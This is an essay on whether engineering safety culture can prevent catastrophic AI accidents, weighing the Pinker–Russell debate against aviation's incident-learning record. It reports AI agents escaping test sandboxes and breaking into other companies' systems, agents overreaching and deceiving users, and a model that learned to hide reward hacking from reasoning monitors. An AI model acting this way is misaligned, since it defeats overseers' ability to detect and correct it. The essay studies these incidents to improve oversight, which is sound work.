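# Can engineering safety culture prevent catastrophic AI accidents?

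## The argument that engineers will keep AI safe

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that lead an organisation's members to treat safety as a goal of their work rather than a limit on it. The idea began in nuclear power and has spread to many other industries. Some scientists and technologists cite it as a reason for calm about artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers already test what they build, monitor how it performs and correct what goes wrong, which has greatly reduced deaths from machines and vehicles. On this view, AI developers will presumably take the same care with a dangerous AI system. Critics answer that some failures may be too sudden or too large for those habits to catch.

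### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety issues at a nuclear plant the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Good procedures did not satisfy the definition if people followed them mechanically. The group also wanted alertness, a questioning attitude and "the prevention of complacency". It expected the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long series of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

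The term "safety culture" was first used to describe what was missing at Chernobyl. In 1992, another IAEA report reviewed new evidence and concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" among Soviet designers, operators and regulators. Many of the right rules existed, but nobody enforced them. A design fault in the control rods, which probably contributed decisively to the explosion, had been discovered at another plant in 1983 but was not corrected.

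In a later IAEA report (2002), the agency's director general called safety culture a vital element in discussions of safety in many industries. The phrase lost precision as it spread. Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists, and lists "the way we do things around here" as one version.

### Accidents, misuse and accidental release

The argument about AI concerns accidents, meaning harm that no person intended, rather than misuse, in which a person chooses to do harm with an AI system. A criminal using a model to break into a bank's computers is misuse, while a company's model wiping a hospital's records because it misread an instruction is an accident, even if the model's steps looked purposeful. Because the distinction depends on what people intend, misalignment (a model pursuing aims or using means that its developers did not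 intend) counts as a source of accidents. Good engineering habits give no protection against a builder who wants to cause harm. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for doubting that AI is dangerous, also separates the deliberate building of a malevolent system from mistakes in design, programming or training.

One route to a catastrophic accident is accidental release, in which a dangerous system reaches the outside world by mistake. A company might deploy a system with an unnoticed fault, or a system might escape a research environment before anyone has decided to deploy it. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a case in which agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's platform. The difference matters for arguments that rely on testing, because a test before deployment can catch a fault in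 a product, but a system can escape during the test.

The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and increasingly AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code, files and networks. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on hard tasks, mostly in software, with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

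### The case for relying on engineers

The Harvard cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that AI is a technology like any other once we set aside the science fiction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since developed this idea at length in *AI as Normal Technology*. Pinker reasons that engineers ordinarily develop a technology in increments, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before they put it to use, and keep adjusting it afterwards.

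Pinker sets these habits in a longer history. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and vehicles. As people came to value human life more highly, governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve regulations, devices and designs. Death rates from such accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99, from their peaks in the first half of the century. Pinker complains that prophets of AI disaster write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines. The figures are strong evidence about accidents that happen often enough to produce statistics, but no such statistics exist for a catastrophe that has never happened.

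Pinker also thinks the familiar disaster scenarios misdescribe what engineers build. In one, an AI system told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town because nobody mentioned the people living there. In another, a system told to make paper clips turns all available matter into paper clips. In a letter published in 2019 on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker wrote that no complex technology serves only one goal, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He calls the scenarios "self-refuting" because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what an instruction means. Pinker considers weighing conflicting goals part of intelligence, so in his view engineers could not leave that ability out and still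 have an intelligent system.

Steven Pinker found the point stated neatly in an interview with his main opponent, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down", Russell had said; they just call it building bridges. Pinker quoted this back to him in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast transcript, and concluded that AI without such idiocies is just AI. But the remark describes what a competent profession expects of itself, so someone can accept it and still doubt that AI developers yet know how to build safe AI, which is roughly Russell's own position.

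Pinker gives a reason to think people would notice a dangerous fault in time. An intelligent system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and experiments take time however fast the computer is. In the 2020 conversation he added that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a system might do, it is also too complicated for the system to foresee how people will react, so the machine will blunder instead of outwitting everybody. This is a strong argument against the idea of a flawless schemer, but a weaker one against the danger from a fast, widely used system that makes mistakes. Part of the 2019 essay is also out of date. Pinker described AI as confined to problems that need no "stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning", but agents now finish day-long programming jobs, which do need it.

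Pinker also argues that alarm itself does harm. Fear after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held back nuclear power, which could have replaced fossil fuels that kill far more people. And clever people who spend their careers on improbable AI catastrophes are not working on climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

Jason Crawford, a former software engineer, founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technological progress. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he writes that for a long time technology came first and safety later. This history fits Pinker's figures but is less reassuring. The first cars had no seat belts or even turn signals. X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. Companies sold untested drugs. Engineers made these things safe by finding the causes of each disaster and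 fixing them, which was reliable but began only after people had died. Over the twentieth century the public came to demand precautions in advance, and got drug trials, building codes and inspections. Crawford sees AI as an example of this newer approach, since researchers were testing for a wide range of harms while the technology was still at the stage of chatbots and image generators. He thinks the demand for early precautions is rational, because people who face few other dangers have more reason to worry about a new one.

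Safety takes deliberate work. Crawford's *Draft for comment*, an early version of an essay on the philosophy of safety, lists what produces it: reporting systems that feed errors back to designers, laws that make factory owners pay for injuries, journalists who expose abuses, and inventors who look for the dangers in their own work. After the biologist Kevin Esvelt thought of a way to use gene editing to spread a trait through a wild population, he worked through the possible misuses before telling even his senior colleague. Crawford acknowledges that such foresight has limits. At first, nobody guessed that X-rays, which people can't see or feel, might hurt them. Alexander Fleming predicted that bacteria would grow resistant to antibiotics, but doctors overprescribed the drugs anyway.

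Crawford believes that safety culture has at times become an obsession that stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments, but he wants to reform it and keep it. His argument is hard to use in support of the view that AI needs no special precaution, because he credits safety to people who insisted on precautions.

### Where Russell and Pinker part

In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied that Pinker had misunderstood what a safety culture is. A working safety culture consists of people who point out ways a design could fail and then work out how to prevent them. Someone who does this for AI is practising safety culture. The failure that worries Russell comes from AI's basic design, which he calls the standard model. People specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, but they cannot write down everything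 they care about or foresee what a far more capable machine would do in pursuit of an incomplete objective.

He added that advanced societies, despite their culture of safety, had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chernobyl is the weaker example, because the nuclear advisers concluded that Soviet plants had almost no safety culture. Fukushima is stronger because, as Russell remarked in 2020, nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety. If defenders explain each disaster by saying that the organisation lacked a real safety culture, they make the claim that safety culture prevents disasters true by definition. The claim is then of no use until somebody can tell beforehand which organisations have a real safety culture.

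Pinker and Russell's sharpest exchange in 2020 was over Pinker's argument about multiple goals, which Russell called a red herring. However many goals engineers give a system, it must combine them into a single ranking of possible futures in order to act. Adding goals changes the ranking but doesn't guarantee that it matches what people want. Suppose people care about a hundred things and the objective includes only ninety. The system scores higher whenever it gains a little on the ninety, however much it sacrifices of the other ten, so a powerful optimiser tends to push the neglected ten to extreme values. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which appears on no list of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, yet plenty of people would be upset if a machine did. Pinker replied that this is an argument against building an all-purpose optimiser with unlimited powers,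 and that engineers build tools for specific problems.

Russell also did not accept that testing AI systems before use would ensure they were safe. Intel had checked the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. A chip only has to calculate correctly, but to gain the same confidence in a system more capable than they are, testers would have to simulate the world it acts in and all the ways it could use that world.

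Pinker conceded that engineers should test "the living daylights out of any system" before it controlled anything, and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. But he did not accept that a machine giving people tumours to study cancer was a reasonable failure mode. He considered such stories "speculations on how the human species might end" that were of no use in ordinary engineering.

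Pinker and Russell both thought catastrophe unlikely. In 2020, Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and would then either restrict further development or work out how to make it safe. His optimism, much like Pinker's, depended on having warning and time. Pinker credits ordinary engineering practice with keeping the risk low and regards talk of extinction as a distraction from it. Russell thinks the practice works only if somebody talks about the worst failures, and that in AI it has to lead to a new basic design. By 2023 he was less sure there would be enough time. He told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone had figured out how to make it safe, although governments' readiness to listen left him more hopeful on balance than he had been a decade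 earlier.

In one anecdote from the conversation, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, told Russell that only extremely stupid people would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell suggested optimising for clicks as an example, and LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. The anecdote could support either side, since a capable company deployed a wrong objective worldwide but also noticed and changed course.

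### Why critics call the argument complacent

Critics use the term "complacency-based argument" for the reasoning that existing safety practice is enough, so catastrophic AI accidents call for no extra precaution. They object that it treats safety as something the profession already has. Russell compared people who want to solve the problem without mentioning it to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept saying that nothing bad was happening. Yampolskiy lists a similar argument under "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically" and answers that cybersecurity has received significant effort and is never completely solved. He also suspects motives, since people whose salaries and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to believe that their product is unsafe. If every organisation says it already does these things, as the nuclear advisers predicted, an AI company's saying so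 is weak evidence that it does.

Defenders of this argument reject the charge of complacency because complacent people stop looking for dangers, and what they describe is largely a search for them. Pinker thinks modern societies are "obsessed with safety", to the point of ludicrous rules about mobile phones near petrol pumps. In his 2019 letter he objected to a related label, "denialism", because it likens a hypothetical danger to climate change, which is established. He also accused Russell of imagining an outlandish machine without safeguards and then announcing that it must have them. Even Yampolskiy, who uses "denial" freely, considers "skepticism" the fairer word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, which nobody can yet test. Crawford agrees that technology's optimists often slide into complacency, and he writes that the move towards anticipating dangers "may not be enough,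 or fast enough".

### The argument as five premises

"Complacent" describes a state of mind, and a calm person may still be right. It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for calm to be justified. Taken together, the defenders' texts rest on five premises:

1. **Builders want safety.** Engineers do not wish to hurt anyone, and companies lose money and reputation when their products do.
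2. **They have methods that deliver it.** Design for several goals, testing before use and constant adjustment will tame AI as they tamed cars and factories.
3. **Faults show themselves before they become catastrophic.** A dangerous system will first fail in small and visible ways.
4. **There is time to correct them.** Developers can understand a fault and repair it before a more capable system carries it further.
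5. **Everyone able to build a dangerous system behaves this way.** A single careless developer could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

The argument fails if any one of its five premises is badly wrong. Builders may sincerely want safety but have no method that works, and a good method of repair can't help if the first visible sign of a fault is the disaster. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 59 percent. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

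The argument may survive if a premise is only partly false, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Early car makers had poor methods, but they had plenty of time, and each crash was small enough that they could learn from thousands of them. If a premise fails completely, existing practice is not enough protection on its own and developers or governments have to add to it, but this does not show that an AI catastrophe is likely.

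## Learning from accidents: what made flying safe, and whether AI can copy it

Commercial flying is the defenders' best example. An airline passenger around 1970 faced roughly forty times the risk of a passenger in recent years. In between, engineers worked with airlines and governments to remove faults, most of which they had not foreseen but found by studying crashes and close calls. They changed both the aircraft and the way crews flew them. This record bears on two of the argument's premises: that faults become apparent before they become catastrophic, and that people have time to correct them.

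### From a crash to a rule

Aviation's learning loop starts with a report. An independent body investigates the causes, a regulator or manufacturer turns the findings into a new rule or design, and operators apply it to every aircraft or crew concerned. Everyone hears about a crash, but only the crew may know about a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly once the controller had cleared their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

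The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics write to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. To learn about mistakes that people would otherwise keep to themselves, the FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

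When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1975. It can recommend rules but cannot write them. This independence matters because the regulator may have approved the faulty part or missed a poor maintenance programme, and an agency investigating itself has reasons not to look for its own mistakes.

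The board also investigates some road accidents, and one of them shows what an outside investigator can add. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The board agreed that both drivers had made errors, but it also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system could not recognise crossing traffic of this kind. Dobbe draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that people who trace an accident back along a single chain of events tend to stop at a broken part or a careless operator, and so miss the design decisions and management habits that will cause the next accident.

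A finding helps only if somebody acts on it. The FAA can issue a directive that binds every American operator of a type of aircraft. Because aircraft of one type are nearly identical, one investigation can lead to the same repair on hundreds of them. Sometimes the action comes too late, as when airlines kept flying the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash and stopped only after a second.

By the late 1990s American airliners crashed so seldom that waiting for the next accident had become a slow way to learn. In 1998 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the country's fatal accident rate by 80 percent by 2007. Its members studied past accidents, picked out the deadliest kinds, such as crews flying a sound aircraft into the ground, and chose the measures likely to save the most lives. Later they also used data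 from ordinary flights to look for hazards before they caused accidents. According to the FAA, the fatality risk had fallen 83 percent by 2008. Aircraft and engines were improving anyway, so the programme was not responsible for the whole decline.

### How fast the risk fell

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tracked airline safety for decades. He measures the chance that a passenger who boards a scheduled flight dies on it. In the slides for a talk, *Airline Safety*, Barnett (2019) called the more familiar count of deaths per 100 million passenger miles "a troubled statistic". Much of the danger lies in taking off and landing, so a longer flight has a lower death rate per mile even though the passenger's risk is about the same.

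The first five figures below appear in *MIT: 'risk of dying in a plane crash has halved every decade'* (newmobility.news, 2024), and the last appears in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

| Period | Worldwide death risk per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
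| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 over the 47.5 years between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, so it halved roughly every nine years. Barnett's own summary, a fall of about 7 percent a year, gives a halving time of nine and a half years. The risk fell faster between the middles of the 1998–2007 and 2008–2017 periods, halving about every six and a half years. From then to the middle of the last period it halved about every nine and a half years, close to the long-run average.

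As MIT News explains, the trend covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so airport security may have produced part of the improvement. Deaths also vary widely from year to year. According to Barnett's slides, accidents killed seven of the four billion people who flew on scheduled commercial flights in 2017. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident with 72 deaths on board in 2023, and seven with 244 deaths in 2024. In 2025, a mid-air collision over Washington and the crash of an Air India flight at Ahmedabad together killed 327 people. Still, the 244 deaths in 2024 were among nearly five billion passengers, or about one in 20 million, in line with the long trend.

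New airlines did not automatically learn aviation's safety lessons. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, new companies started flying jets. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* reports that in 1979–86 these companies together had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established airlines, although most of them had no fatal accidents. Both groups had the same regulator, so the established airlines were presumably safer partly because of their own training and habits. This casts doubt on the premise that everyone able to build a dangerous AI system will be careful, because a new AI company can buy chips and hire engineers without acquiring safe habits.

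### What the loop needs, and what AI offers

Aviation could learn from its failures because there were many of them and the industry survived each one. Failures were also hard to hide, and investigators could usually trace them to a cause. Aircraft designs changed slowly, so a lesson from one crash still applied to the aircraft flying ten years later.

AI produces enough failures to learn from. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. More followed that summer, after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents in which they had broken into other organisations'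 systems, PBS reported. That rate is low, about one in 47,000 runs, but a company that does hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several such incidents. Insurance Journal (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had found further escapes, none of which was thought to have left the company's network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then documented 19 actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

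The industry could survive all of these failures, and most happened in testing, where developers can learn from them before customers are affected. AI is better placed in this respect than early aviation, which learned largely from fatal crashes. But small failures help prevent large ones only if they share causes. The United crew's near miss had the same cause as the TWA crash, so a warning would have helped. Some AI failures are probably like this, since a gap in a test environment that lets out a model searching for answers would also let out a model with worse aims. However, nobody has shown that the flaws in weak models' motives are small versions of those a much stronger model would have.

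AI failures are much easier to miss than plane crashes. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in July, when OpenAI's trouble prompted it to look. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Agents can also hide what they do. Of METR's 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so investigators still had a record of at least these incidents.

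Tracing a failure to its cause is harder still. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for understanding incidents involving agents, because investigators need structured details such as the user's prompts. In aviation, flight recorders supply much of the detail investigators need. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not preserve about 10 percent of the logs of its agents' activity (Fortune, 2026). Even with complete logs, an investigator can't remove and examine a broken part of a neural network. When OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents, they put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that gave agents a way to reach the internet, and on tasks so hard, or even impossible, that the agents were driven to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI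 agents did more than first thought*. Other companies can act on these findings, but the findings don't explain why one model gives in to such pressure and another doesn't.

An airliner type flies for decades, while AI companies replace their best models within months. Lessons about test environments will carry over from one model to the next, but lessons about a particular model's behaviour may not.

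### Who has to report

An AI company usually knows about its own near misses before anyone else, so it matters a lot whether the company has to report them. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that definition after the Hugging Face break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

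It was doubtful whether the break-in met all these tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that California's law excludes incidents during the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest part was showing increased catastrophic risk when the damage had been modest. A state can seldom judge that risk until it has the facts that a report is meant to supply.

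California officials effectively settled the question at a hearing in August 2026, when Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency services office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious ones. But an incident in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company is not trivial. Under a similar rule, United would not have had to report its near miss in 1974, because nobody was hurt.

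A report would not have told the state much in any case. Arnold and Llerena found that the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, and the outside investigation took place on OpenAI's terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. Leveson's approach would put those questions near the centre of an investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

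GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, examined the gaps in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Kara makes seven recommendations, and most have a counterpart in aviation:

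- Developers would have to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Independent investigators would examine the serious ones, with better means of identifying whose agent was responsible and with data that developers had been obliged to keep.
- Companies that reported early and candidly might get some legal protection, much as pilots do when they write to NASA.
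- Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them and passed the lessons on.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and bases its advice on case studies of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports and creating an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but in 2025 the Future of Life Institute could find few details of how they use the arrangement.

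The companies may not resist all of this. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had not supported the law until the governor signed it, so the company seems to have learned something from the incident about regulation as well as containment.

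### A correction that hid the fault

Even a company that tries to fix a fault can make matters worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of another model, to check for shortcuts. For example, a coding model might alter a test so that its broken program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets the reward for a task without doing it.

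Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026, introducing it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). With the release, Google described what happened when it accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts reach a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Both will improve its score if the training system bases the reward partly on the written reasoning.

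Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words connected with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

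Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some batch of work at the start, and that the number grew by 26 percent, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did. It would then have taken 126 at the end. The shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the ones it left out, which developers could not see there, would have roughly quadrupled from about 11 to about 46.

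The experiment was small, and the model never became a product. But in a similar run by Google, where the training system no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

OpenAI had already published a paper in 2025 showing that models trained under this sort of pressure learn to hide their intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stated the lesson as a rule that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the reasoning they use to check it. Yet Anthropic later broke the rule by accident more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8 percent of training episodes. (CoT stands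 for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing, and one of them, Opus 4.6, also had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, thinks a simple audit would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same sample would have had at most a 1 percent chance of catching it. Redwood guesses that one person could have set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it argued that they were safe, so the lapse is weaker evidence of how the company handles measures it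 considers central.

If AI were regulated like aviation, a directive issued after the first error would have required Anthropic, Google and every other company to check for it. Instead, the lesson was in a published paper, and no company was required to apply it, or to apply it well.

### Where AI can learn faster

The same episodes also give the defenders some support. Google and Anthropic published errors that outsiders were unlikely to discover. Redwood could make its criticism only because Anthropic had disclosed its errors, and it thanks the company for this and urges it to continue. Early car makers and drug companies were not known for announcing their mistakes, and an industry that hid them would be in a far worse position.

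Repairs can be quick too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and within days the company had restored the earlier version for everybody. Airlines often need longer than that to inspect their aircraft for a single suspect part. OpenAI then explained publicly which changes had probably combined to cause the problem and why its checks had not stopped the update. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

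AI investigators can also put the same model back in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail to see whether the fault returns. An aircraft crashes only once, so crash investigators have to work from wreckage and recordings. But rerunning a model requires access to it, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI did not give the outside investigators the internal model that was largely responsible for starting the attack.

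## Showing that a system is safe before it is used

When even one accident would be catastrophic, engineers can't wait to learn from it and have to show in advance that a design is safe enough. They have done this for decades with bridges, aircraft and reactors, and Pinker draws on that experience when he expects them to test AI thoroughly before trusting it. The methods depend on knowing what a system should do and where people will use it. Even in nuclear power, where engineers calculate risks more thoroughly than in almost any other industry, the results have been less reliable than they looked.

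### How engineers justify a design in advance

Showing that a system is safe usually starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers go through the design part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. They also start from a disaster, such as an explosion, and trace back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Engineers then leave room for error. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154 percent of the expected maximum load. This safety margin covers weak metal, freak gusts and mistakes in the calculations. Engineers can set it because they can measure the load on a wing and the wing's strength in the same units.

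Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. In a typical nuclear plant, metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. If the normal cooling fails, emergency pumps take over, and diesel generators run them if the power goes out.

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are. Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its generators then fail one time in 1,000, and engineers fail to restore power before the batteries run down one time in ten. Multiplying the three gives one meltdown by this route in 200,000 years. Analysts do the same for every other route they can think of and add up the results, so the total leaves out any route they miss.

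*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case makes a claim, such as "this platform is safe enough for a crew of 200 to work on", gives the argument for it, and backs each step with evidence such as test results or calculations. It also states the conditions in which the claim holds, so if the crew doubles or the platform starts handling a different gas, somebody has to make the case again.

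Britain adopted safety cases for its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators should have to convince a regulator that their platforms were safe, instead of just following a list of rules. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know the system best, but it also tempts them to argue for a conclusion they have already reached. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had treated the work as paperwork because the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years and they assumed it was safe.

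### What a clean test record proves

Instead of arguing that a system is safe, engineers can run it many times and see whether it fails. Suppose a machine fails on average once in 1,000 uses. It has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, and a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000. So if a machine gets through 3,000, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses on average.

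In general, after *n* trials without failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, or *p* is about 3/*n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car was at least as safe as those drivers, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20 percent would take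 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

Even a car exactly twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail such a trial, because it would have only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After a single death, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Driverless-car companies have since built up long records, but largely by carrying passengers, which means much of the evidence came from cars already in use.

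Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter target, usually less than one failure in a billion hours for systems whose failure would bring the aircraft down. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish that software meets this target. By the 3/*n* rule, a single computer would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need more than 300 years.

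Butler and Finelli also considered running several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and using the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, the combination could be extremely safe even if each version was fairly unreliable. But testers would need the same impossible amount of time to show that the failures were independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

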